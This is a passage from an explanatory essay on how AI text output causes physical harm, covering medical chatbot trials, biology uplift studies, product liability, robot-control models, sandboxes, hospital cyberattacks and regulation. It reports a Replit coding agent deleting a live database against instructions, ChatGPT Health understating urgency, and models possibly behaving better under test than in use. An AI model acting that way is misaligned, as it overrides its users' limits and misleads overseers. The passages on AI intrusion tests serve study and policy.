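Participants lost the benefit of the models' knowledge in two stages. First, they left important details out of their opening message in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with about 95% when they had the full description. Second, participants had to pick out the good suggestions, and most final answers contained none of them. A model typically offered about two possible conditions, and only a third of its suggestions were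 correct.

The models also gave inconsistent answers. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One was advised to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care.

The trial shows that a model that does well on a medical exam may still not help its user. It does not show that chatbots lead people to take more dangerous actions, because the control group made about as many wrong choices. People with a real headache may describe it better than people reading about an imaginary one. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing details.

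Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with an AI model playing the patients. The simulated patients got better results than the real participants, and their scores only weakly predicted how real people would do. The second, more realistic stage of testing in the FDA's discussion paper would therefore be very important.

Researchers have also tested ChatGPT Health, a newer OpenAI product, using written scenarios instead of members of the public. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting, according to TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*. It was more likely to suggest less urgent care when the user played down the symptoms, and it did not always refer people with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line.

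According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect typical use, because people are meant to ask follow-up questions and add context. That is a fair criticism of a test based on fixed scenarios, but participants in the British trial could ask as many follow-up questions as they liked and still did worse than the models did when given one complete description.

### Evidence that chatbots help

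Case reports and lawsuits give a one-sided picture of chatbots, because someone who reaches the hospital in time thanks to a chatbot has no reason to sue and rarely appears in a medical journal.

The best evidence of benefit to the public comes from mental health. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a randomized trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built. The 210 participants had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at risk of an eating disorder. Among those with depression who used Therabot, symptoms fell by about half on average, much more than in the control group. But the control group was on a waiting list, so part of the improvement may have come from receiving any attention at all. Staff also monitored the conversations and could step in, which does not happen when somebody uses a general chatbot alone.

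In a 2024 survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, 30 said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These are the users' own accounts, like the bromide patient's, and deserve about the same weight.

Chatbots can also help people by assisting the professionals who treat them. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, studied nearly 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians who had an AI tool that commented on their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study did not find a clear difference in how patients fared afterward.

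It is less certain whether newer chatbots improve ordinary people's decisions. A registered trial listed on Syfrah addresses this question by comparing the Chinese model DeepSeek with a search engine for diagnosing common illnesses. For now, the studies support only the conclusions that some chatbots help some people and that a good product needs testing with its real users. None of them compares the injuries chatbots cause with those they prevent.

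### Novices in a biology laboratory

Text might also help someone who wants to hurt others. Ng's comparison with an Olympic medal implies that the physical work would defeat most such people. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted tasks that model the work of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the best language models of the time, with some of the models' safety filters off.

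Few people in either group completed the core tasks, only four of the 77 with language models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%). People with models did somewhat better on most individual tasks and tended to get further before failing. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

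The result supports Ng's point about physical skill, but it is not strong evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of people with models and 12% of those without to complete the core tasks, so they overestimated both the success rates and the gap between the groups.

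Models helped much more with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and programming tasks from about 5% to more than 17%. The contrast suggests that laboratory work was the larger obstacle, at least for those models.

Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The result is also an average, so it is a poor guide to the rare person with unusual skill and determination, who matters most for this kind of risk. However, the researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

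### A mushroom guide and an aeronautical chart

Under American law, someone injured by text can seek money in two main ways. In a negligence case, the injured person has to prove that someone was careless. Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product must pay for the injuries it causes even if the maker was careful. Whether text counts as a product can therefore decide a case.

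In November 1964 an airliner hit high ground while approaching Las Vegas, killing all 29 people aboard. The crew had a chart made by Jeppesen, a company that turns government data into diagrams for pilots. All the words and numbers on the chart were correct, but its view from above covered 15 miles and its side view only three, and the two appeared to be drawn to the same scale. This made the chart misleading at a glance, which was how pilots expected to use it when they bought it. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), a federal appeals court upheld the finding that the chart was a defective product.

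Ten years later, the same court ruled for the publisher in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*. Two people had needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they picked relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to tell which were safe. The court considered an aeronautical chart a technical tool, like a compass, but saw the mushroom guide as ideas and expression, like a book about how to use a compass. It feared that strict liability would discourage people from publishing. It also held that a publisher has no duty to check the facts in the books it sells.

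For reasons of free speech, the court left the cost of the poisoning with the readers, though it did not deny that the book had played a part. It also suggested that software might be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

A program that prints an insulin dose is much like the chart, since it turns data into a figure that people use without reworking it. A chatbot is harder to classify because it can discuss the history of mushroom hunting, as a book does, and then identify the mushroom in a user's photograph, which is closer to what a compass does. A chatbot also writes its answer for one person who has described their situation, whereas the publisher in *Winter* sold the same text to every reader.

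### Rulings on chatbots

The leading American decision came in a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on an app called Character.AI. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as a failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

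Judges at this stage assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway did not find that the app caused the death. No jury decided the question either. In January 2026 the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others.

A case about financial harm shows how one Canadian tribunal treated reliance on a chatbot's answer. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could apply for a discount after his trip. The airline's policy did not allow this. The airline argued that he could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website, but in 2024 the British Columbia tribunal ruled that he had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. It ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

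In the second case, ChatGPT gave a journalist false output stating that a radio host, Mark Walters, had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong, checked the claim and did not publish it. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. Both courts considered whether the reader had good reason to believe the text. A patient is less able than a journalist to check a claim, and may have good reason to believe a product marketed for health.

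### Software as a product in the European Union

The EU's Court of Justice reached a conclusion similar to *Winter* in the 2021 *Krone* case. An Austrian newspaper had printed a health tip that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court ruled that wrong advice does not make a newspaper a defective product, although other kinds of legal claim might still be possible.

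An EU directive on product liability, adopted in 2024, expressly covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026; claims over older products will generally fall under the previous rules. It exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. The injuries it covers include medically recognized damage to mental health.

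The directive also makes some cases easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may have to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. That could help someone who has a record of a chatbot's advice but no means of examining the model.

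However, the directive's introduction states that information is not a product and that the rules should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. If a chatbot repeated the horseradish mistake, its maker could argue that information, rather than a product, injured the reader. The reader could reply that a program giving wrong treatment times is defective software. The reader seems to have the better argument when the program was made to give such answers, as an insulin calculator is. Courts will probably take years to settle the question for general chatbots.

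### Does the reader's choice break the chain?

The main objection to blaming text is that an adult who reads a suggestion can ignore it, check it or ask a doctor. On this view, the decision to act is a new cause that makes the earlier words legally irrelevant. The objection applies fairly well to the bromide case, because the man designed his own experiment, bought the chemical and kept taking it for three months.

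Courts sometimes accept the argument that the reader's own action caused the harm, but not when that action was foreseeable. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, provides that someone who carelessly gives false information can be liable for physical harm if another person reasonably relies on it. For example, a doctor who tells a patient to take ten times the right dose cannot escape responsibility by arguing that the patient chose to take the pills.

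A speaker can be held responsible for what listeners do to strangers. In 1970 a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the area. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because the station could have foreseen that young drivers would race. The dead man had not chosen to follow any advice, so the argument about choice could not apply to him.

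Suicide is harder to attribute to someone else's words because courts have traditionally treated it as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions such as hospitals that have a duty to protect a patient. In 1988 a California appeals court rejected a claim that Ozzy Osbourne's music had led a 19-year-old to kill himself, since the songs were not directed at anyone in particular. But in 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend to kill himself. She knew his state of mind and was responding to him directly.

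A chatbot's replies, like Carter's messages, answer a particular person who may have described their state of mind, but nobody at the company took part in the conversation or intended the result. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop or use AI from avoiding liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or had another cause.

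Chatbot makers would find it hard to deny that they could foresee people relying on their products for health advice. OpenAI has estimated how many people ask ChatGPT about health each day, and it sells a product for answering health questions. A warning to consult a doctor may make reliance less reasonable, but it carries less weight when the next sentence gives an exact dose.

The objection is stronger as an argument about dividing blame. Many American courts reduce what an injured person can recover in proportion to their own fault, and the EU directive allows similar reductions. A court could find that the man who ate bromide was mostly responsible for his illness and that the answer he read still contributed to it. An adult with a chemistry question and no urgency has more choice than a frightened parent at night, and a child in crisis has the least.

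## When text is passed to machines

A person can ignore a chatbot's suggestion, but nobody has that chance when the output goes straight to another program. A language model produces tokens, which are short pieces of text such as words, parts of words or numbers. Other software then displays the tokens, runs them as code or sends them to a machine. "Text-only" therefore describes how a model is connected, and the same model can be text-only in one product and control equipment in another.

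### One string, four connections

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) gives the string "1 128 91 241 5 101 127" as an example of output from a Google DeepMind model that controls a robot. The string's effect depends on what receives it.

On a screen, the string is a row of numbers that few readers would know how to use. Displaying it is therefore less dangerous than displaying "10 units" to a patient holding a syringe.

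Someone might instead run the string as code in a sandbox. The programming language Python would reject it, because seven numbers in a row are not a valid instruction. Adding a few characters could turn it into a command that saves the numbers to a file, but the only effect would be a new file in a restricted folder.

Suppose the string goes to outside software that runs the ventilation in a laboratory building. This software reads each number as a setting for one of seven vents, from 0 for closed to 255 for fully open. The fifth vent would be about 2% open. If that vent served a room where people use solvents, fumes could build up.

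The fourth connection is to a robot arm, which the string was written to control. RT-2's format has eight values: whether the task is finished, how far to move the robot's hand in three directions, how far to rotate it around three axes, and how far to extend the gripper. (The published example has only seven.) Each movement value is a position on a scale of 256 equal steps. If the scale for one direction ran from 5 centimeters one way to 5 centimeters the other, 128 would mean almost no movement and 241 would mean about 4.4 centimeters. The language model is the controller in a control loop: software converts its numbers, the arm moves, a camera takes another picture, and the model produces the next string.

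### How a language model moves a robot

Models of this kind are called vision-language-action models. They take in camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the banana on the plate", and output movements.

The researchers built RT-2 from models that could already answer questions about pictures. They continued training these models on web data and on recordings collected from 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen. One model already had a separate token for every whole number up to 1,000, so the researchers used those tokens for the 256 steps. The other did not, so they reassigned its 256 least-used tokens. RT-2 can choose only from valid action tokens when asked for a robot action, but it can answer questions about pictures in ordinary language.

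*Open X-Embodiment* (2023) notes that developers can adapt any trained vision-language model to control robots as RT-2 does. In the standard design, according to *M2Tok* (2026), a model handles action tokens just as it handles text tokens.

RT-2 was too large to run on the robots, so it ran on a cloud service that they contacted over the network. The largest version produced one to three commands a second. Ng described a model in a data center as math. That description fits RT-2, but its output also moved a robot arm in another building.

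*VLA-0* (Goyal, Hadfield and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes an even simpler method. The researchers trained a small version of the Chinese model Qwen to write movements as whole numbers separated by spaces, without changing its structure or vocabulary. Training took about 32 hours on eight processors. After 100 demonstrations of each of four tasks, such as picking up a banana, the model controlled a real robot arm. Its average success rate was 12.5 percentage points higher than that of a model trained on far more data from the same type of arm.

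Both models needed extra training, so these results do not mean that an ordinary chatbot could do a robot's job. But training only makes the movements useful, and a robot that accepts strings of numbers may carry out any valid string, including one from a model that has never processed an image of a robot.

Many newer robot models no longer write movements as text. According to *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026), early models predicted action tokens, while newer ones pass information from the vision-language model to a separate component that generates continuous movement. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Poria, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) explains that models changed because rounding movements to fixed steps loses precision and generating tokens one at a time limits a robot to about three to five commands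 a second. Researchers are still improving the token method, though. *TOAST* (2026) describes models that predict a sequence of tokens, which software then decodes into continuous movements. A rule that exempted models with text output could therefore treat two robots doing the same job differently.

These models are becoming more capable. In July 2026, Google DeepMind presented a single model that could control a humanoid robot's whole body, although its dexterity still lagged (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*). *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes the successor, announced in November, as improving dexterity, reliability and safety. Poria and colleagues warn that such systems can hurt people directly, without any human supervision, for example if a rescue robot moves clumsily and injures a disaster victim. In late 2025, they found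 that the models still made mistakes on tasks as simple as opening a drawer.

### What a sandbox protects

A correctly configured sandbox protects whatever is outside it, even if the code inside is faulty and damages the files in its own folder. A sandbox is therefore a good place to run unchecked code, including code written by an AI agent.

A closed sandbox is often inconvenient, so people give the programs inside it extra permissions. One is network access, which an agent may need to read documentation or download software. An unrestricted connection also lets the agent's code send commands to any service that will accept them. Administrators can reduce this risk by allowing connections only to a short list of addresses.

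Agents are also commonly allowed to use credentials, such as passwords and digital keys. An agent that reschedules hospital appointments, for example, needs a login for the scheduling system. The sandbox cannot control the changes the agent makes in that system, so the account's permissions have to limit them. If the account has full access, the agent could cancel every appointment, which a read-only account would prevent.

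In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of an app that the investor Jason Lemkin was building. He had told the agent not to change anything, but the system still allowed it to alter the database. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, so that an agent's mistake during development would not affect real records. Nobody was hurt, but an agent could make the same kind of mistake with a hospital's medication records.

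Saved files are easier to overlook. Suppose an engineer asks an agent for a script that sets the speed of a water pump, tests it in a sandbox, saves it and later runs it on the plant's own computer. The script now has the engineer's access, and the sandbox no longer limits it. As with AI-written code in aircraft, safety depends on how well people check the code before it runs.

People grant these permissions for good reasons, so they are not defects in the sandbox, and most of the time nothing goes wrong. But knowing that a program "runs in a sandbox" is little help in judging its risk without a list of its permissions. A sandboxed insulin program with network access and a login for the hospital's ordering system could turn "10 units" into an order.

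### When ordinary computer failures reach patients

Computer failures can also injure people by cutting off information. Synnovis laboratories test blood for hospitals and family doctors in southeast London. On June 3, 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis with ransomware, which encrypts files so their owner can't use them. NHS England's *Synnovis Ransomware Cyber-Attack* lists King's College Hospital and Guy's and St Thomas' among the affected hospitals. The BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* reports that the attack disrupted more than 10,000 appointments. Manx Radio reports that it delayed 1,100 cancer treatments and postponed more than 1,000 operations.

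In June 2025, the trust that runs King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. TechRadar's *Ransomware disruptions contributed to a patient death, NHS finds* reports that the trust's safety investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait, caused by the attack, for a blood test result. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) calls this the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed that a cyberattack had caused or contributed to a death. In its statement, the trust did not name the other factors or say that the patient would have survived with a prompt result.

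In 2020, a ransomware attack closed the emergency department of a Düsseldorf hospital, and an ambulance had to take a critically ill woman to another city, where she died. German prosecutors could not show that she would have survived without the delay.

Statistics can reveal harm that investigations of single deaths miss. In a 2023 study, Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. They based the estimate on death rates among patients who were already in the hospital when an attack began. The study cannot identify which patients died because of an attack.

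On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent a faulty configuration file to computers running its Falcon software. The file contained data for Falcon to use, not a new program. It required Falcon to check a 21st value when only 20 were available, and the resulting error crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million computers. Staff had to repair many of them by hand.

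Hospitals canceled procedures, and emergency call centers in several US states had trouble taking calls. In 2025, Jeffrey Tully and colleagues at the University of California San Diego published a study of 2,232 American hospitals whose internet-connected services they had been monitoring. They detected disruptions at 759 (34%). Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239, such as access to health records, directly involved patient care. CrowdStrike rejected the findings, saying the researchers had not verified that the affected networks ran its software.

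The study measured interrupted services, not injuries. No widely reported official finding attributes a death to the CrowdStrike outage. The evidence of physical harm is therefore stronger for the Synnovis attack, even though the outage affected many more computers. The Synnovis disruption lasted months, whereas many hospitals recovered from the outage within hours.

Both failures endangered patients without requiring a pump or radiation machine to malfunction. Clinicians lacked information they needed, much of it text. A blood test result may be only a few words and numbers, but a doctor may be unable to start treatment safely without it.

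### From office networks to industrial equipment

AI could make attacks like the one on Synnovis easier to carry out. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a well-secured simulated company network without human help, in tests with their cyber safeguards switched off.

A simulated office network differs from a power plant or a hospital ward. An intruder who can read a company's email may not have access to its machinery or know which valve would cause an explosion. However, an attacker can sometimes hurt people without reaching the machinery. The Synnovis attack, for example, disrupted care through office-type systems.

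AISI has published less about operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, but one of its simulations, Cooling Tower, focuses on it. AISI reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the simulated network. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no defenders, and the model started with access to it. AISI says the results do not show how well models would do against defended systems in the real world.

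Attackers have already used AI against companies that run hazardous equipment. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, including chemical manufacturers. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic described the campaign as espionage and reported no interference with machinery.

Plant operators may also introduce AI themselves, to save money or make better decisions. In December 2025, agencies from the United States, Australia and several allied countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published joint advice on doing this safely. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* advises against using large language models to make safety decisions in these systems. It also lists two risks that do not require an attacker.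 The first is that an AI system's model of a plant may become less accurate over time, for example as equipment wears, which would be a version of the problem in the Learjet accident. The second is that using AI may lead to safety processes being bypassed.

NAES, a company that runs power plants, interprets the guidance to mean that operators should establish whether an AI system only makes recommendations or can directly influence controls. It considers advisory systems generally less risky in a plant. This supports part of the case for treating text differently, because trained operators can check a recommendation against their instruments.

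Researchers are still studying how safely AI models behave in such settings. The US Department of Energy describes a testbed called Mjölnir that measures how easily attackers can manipulate a model or extract sensitive data from it. Utilities could use the results to decide where AI is safe enough to use. There is little public evidence on how often AI systems already used in plants cause dangerous errors.

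### What stops a bad command

Engineers can reply that a bad command often has no effect, because interlocks like those on the Therac-20 can block it. Many plants also keep their control equipment on a separate network and let staff operate it by hand. These protections work the same way whether a bad command comes from a language model, a hacker or a tired employee.

Manual control limited the damage when hackers attacked three Ukrainian electricity companies in December 2015. The hackers used the companies' own control systems to disconnect substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Staff restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and switching the equipment back on by hand. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them.

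An operator also stopped a bad command at a water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, in February 2021. Someone raised the setting for lye, which controls acidity, from 100 parts per million to 11,100. The operator saw the change and reversed it at once. Officials said that the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers and that other checks would have detected the problem first. They blamed an intruder, but a former city manager later said that it had probably been an employee's mistake, against which the safeguards would have been just as useful.

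At a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, attackers put malicious software in the safety controllers, which are meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. The controllers detected an error and shut down part of the plant, and nobody was hurt. The same thing had happened two months earlier, but staff thought an ordinary fault had caused that shutdown. The fail-safe design worked both times, but the attack showed that attackers can target safety systems that run on software.

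Isolating a network from the internet may not protect it either. Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz had no direct internet connection, but malicious software called Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, reached it and is thought to have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Manual controls are also little help if operators have no reason to use them, and at Natanz the operators' screens displayed normal readings while the centrifuges spun at damaging speeds.

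These incidents show that physical safeguards can stop serious harm, but not how often they do. Failures that hurt nobody may never become public, and plant operators have reason to keep successful attacks quiet. Safeguards also vary widely between workplaces. A petrochemical plant may have several independent ways to shut down, while a small laboratory may connect a robot arm to a model with an emergency stop button as the only safeguard.

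Interlocks are least useful when the danger comes from missing information. In those cases, hospitals need slower backups, such as paper records and couriers, to keep working. After the Synnovis attack, London hospitals could not match patients' blood types as quickly as usual, so they relied more on type O blood, which doctors can give to most patients. The health service had to ask the public to donate more type O.

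## Whether review belongs at the point of use or at the model

Because safeguards vary, the same bad command from the same AI model can be harmless in one workplace and deadly in another. An examiner who looked only at the model would miss this difference. Aviation, medical and vehicle regulators therefore focus on the point of use, although some governments have begun to review foundation models too.

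### Why regulators start with the product

Where software is used determines how badly a mistake in it can hurt someone. The FAA might put a routine that rounds numbers at level E in a seat-back screen and at level A in a flight control computer, even if the code is identical. Engineers overlooked this when they took software that had been safe on the Ariane 4 rocket and reused it on the Ariane 5, which it helped destroy.

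A product also has a maker that a regulator can hold to account. When Waymo's cars passed school buses, NHTSA knew which company to question. Finding one responsible party is much harder for code that thousands of companies have copied and changed.

Tests are easier to design when the software has a defined purpose. An examiner can give an insulin calculator a known glucose reading and expect exactly 1 unit. A foundation model might be asked for a poem, a tax letter or an insulin dose, and no list of expected answers covers them all. The FDA described a similar difficulty in 2024, writing that it may struggle to assign a risk class to a generative AI device if the limits of its intended use are unclear.

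### What high assurance costs

Careful review is expensive, so regulators have to choose where to require it. *They Write the Right Stuff* (1996), by the journalist Charles Fishman, describes the group of about 260 people who maintained the Space Shuttle's flight software. They had a budget of $35 million a year for 420,000 lines of code, or about $83 per line, and the last three versions at the time had one error each. At the same rate, a program of 30 million lines, roughly the size of a modern web browser, would cost $2.5 billion a year.

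Mathematical proof can give even stronger assurance. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The team spent about 2 person-years designing and writing the 8,700 lines of code and about 20 on the proof, though nearly half of that went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. AI can now write long computer-checked proofs, which should reduce the work. People still have to decide what the specification should require, and Leveson traced the accidents she has seen to faulty requirements.

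The FDA's fees also rise with risk. In fiscal year 2026, the standard fee was $26,067 for a 510(k) review and $579,272 for premarket approval.

These figures support concentrating effort where a failure could kill someone, but they do not show whether to examine the product or the model. If 200 medical products use the same model, one thorough examination of the model might cost less than 200 partial ones.

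### Chatbots without a licensed product

Review at the point of use leaves a gap when no licensed product stands between the model and the person. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's authority. It quotes Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, who considers these chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. It also quotes Luis Gil Abinader of the nonprofit Generation Patient, who wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

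The gap comes from how US law defines a device, not from the idea of reviewing uses. A consumer chatbot is a finished product with a known maker, and in Howard's terms it is a deployment. Congress could require that a chatbot millions of people consult about medicine be tested for that use, even if its maker never advertises it as medical. An agency could then test it with actors playing patients, as the FDA has suggested for devices.

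Businesses would probably resist. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks the FDA not to presume that a function is riskier because patients use it. It argues that a tool that suggests a topic for a future appointment is much less risky than one that recommends an immediate change of medication. That is a good reason to distinguish between kinds of answer, but one chatbot can give both kinds in the same conversation.

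### One model inside many products

Companies that test their products separately can all miss a fault in the model they share. Suppose 100 companies build medical products on one model, and the model makes a certain dangerous mistake once in 10,000 answers. If each company tests 1,000 answers, each has only about a 10% chance of seeing the mistake. Across all 100 companies it would appear about ten times, and someone who could combine the results would see a pattern, but each company that saw it might dismiss it as an oddity.

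The companies also may not control when the model changes. For example, an insulin adviser might always have written "10 units". If the model's developer releases an update, the adviser could start writing "10U" even though its maker changed nothing. Hospitals discourage that abbreviation because a reader can mistake the U for a zero and give 100 units. The dose calculation is still correct, but the nurse is now using a product that differs slightly from the one the FDA reviewed.

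The FDA asked in August 2026 how device makers should detect and evaluate such updates. For changes in general, it is considering options that range from a record in the manufacturer's own files to FDA authorization before the change takes effect, according to Arnold & Porter. A predetermined change control plan could cover some updates, but a device maker cannot easily describe in advance how another company will change its own model.

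A device maker can use its contract to require advance notice of changes, or to keep a fixed version until it has repeated its tests. It could also run the same test questions every night and compare the answers, as Innolitics proposed to the FDA in 2024. Nightly tests would catch the new abbreviation only if someone had set the program to check for it.

### Master files for foundation models

In its August paper, the FDA wrote that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". The agency would have the manufacturer evaluate the finished device, not the foundation model by itself. But the manufacturer may know little about how the developer trained or tested the model.

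Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains the FDA's suggested remedy, a voluntary master file. The model's developer would send the FDA confidential information, such as the model's design, the origins of its training data, its known failures and its results on health-related tests. The file might also include commitments about updates. With the developer's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its own application, and FDA reviewers could then read it. Several device makers could use the same file, so the developer would not have to answer the same questions for each one.

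Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, told MedTech Dive that the idea is similar to a system for drugs. A company that makes gel capsules may want to keep its recipe secret from the drug companies it supplies, but the FDA needs to know what is in the capsule.

A master file would not approve the model for any medical use, and the device maker would remain responsible for showing that its product is safe. Yet the FDA could learn from the file about a failure that the device maker does not know about, even though the device maker designs the tests and safeguards.

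Few model developers may also choose to participate. The FDA recognizes that they have "limited incentive to disclose" such information, and a company with hundreds of millions of general users may gain little from a few device makers. But Innolitics thinks developers might publish more to attract medical customers.

Other industries let suppliers submit evidence about a component once. Since 2004, the FAA has had a process for accepting reusable software components, such as an operating system that several aircraft use. The supplier provides evidence about the component, and each aircraft project must show that it uses the component as the supplier assumed. ISO 26262 has a similar arrangement for car parts whose makers do not yet know which car they will go into. Both arrangements depend on a written description of what the component does, and nobody has a complete one for a foundation model.

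A formal FDA policy may be years away. Covington points out that the agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and issued the main guidance years later. The 2026 paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

### An approval system for frontier models

Some people want a government agency to approve the most advanced models, often called frontier models, before release. The psychologist Gary Marcus and OpenAI's Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that they favored some form of licensing. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the FDA's methods would suit these models. Daniel Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the agency.

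Under approval regulation, a company must test a product, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. Testing and approval strengthen each other. Companies test more than they otherwise would because they need the approval, and the regulator can insist on good tests because it can refuse approval. A drug company also has a reason to protect its reputation with the agency, because it expects to bring more products there.

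Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make approval work for drugs. The regulator can identify the product, usually a particular molecule, and the company responsible for it. Researchers know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur. The regulator can see that trials are taking place, and a company would find it hard to sell an unapproved drug widely without anyone noticing.

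Frontier models meet these conditions less well. A drug's molecule stays the same, but another company can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, so it is unclear when a changed model becomes a new product that needs its own approval. These changes also make evidence harder to combine, because reports about a model may come from many altered versions, while reports from thousands of patients who took the same drug are comparable.

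Testing is the larger difficulty, because nobody can assign reliable probabilities to harms that have never happened, or test for harms nobody has imagined. In some tests, experts try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare these to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than in use.

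Approval at release may also come too late. An unapproved drug on a shelf endangers few people, but someone could steal an unreleased model and run it. A regulator worried about theft might therefore need to approve a model's training as well as its release, which would be much more intrusive.

Even the FDA has trouble enforcing its testing requirements once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. AI developers face far less supervision than banks, which US agencies oversee with more than 60,000 examiners.

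Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that a regulator could detect it through data centers, and high costs may limit the field to a few companies that an agency could watch. Better tests would help too. If one country acted alone, developers might move abroad, so countries would need to coordinate.

They also expect governments to learn from lighter rules first, as happened with drugs. In 1906, Congress let the government act against bad drugs, but only after they were on sale. It added review before sale in the 1930s, and in 1962 it began requiring proof that a drug works. They acknowledge that with this gradual approach, it might take a catastrophe for governments to first learn that the rules are too light.

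Their analysis concerns catastrophic risks from frontier models, so it applies less to wrong medical advice. Researchers know many of the harms such advice can cause and can measure how often a chatbot gives a dangerous answer. The objection about testing is therefore weaker for medical advice, though the problem of changing models remains.

### Lessons from drug regulation

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) reaches similar conclusions from a different starting point. The institute is critical of large technology companies and wants stronger regulation, but takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency. It finds that the FDA's approach transfers most directly to applications, where an examiner can check whether a product is safe and works. For foundation models, it warns that identifying possible harms in advance may be impossible, and suggests that financial regulation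 could be a better guide.

The institute nevertheless wants model developers to document their models and training data. It argues that nobody can properly evaluate products built on a model without this information. The FDA's master file proposal similarly treats information about the model as necessary for reviewing the product, but the institute would make disclosure mandatory.

AI Now also emphasizes how much the FDA has taught the public about drugs. Companies had little reason to study how their drugs worked until they needed evidence to enter the market. The institute thinks a regulator should ask for proof of benefit as well as safety, because a risk can be worth taking only if the product helps.

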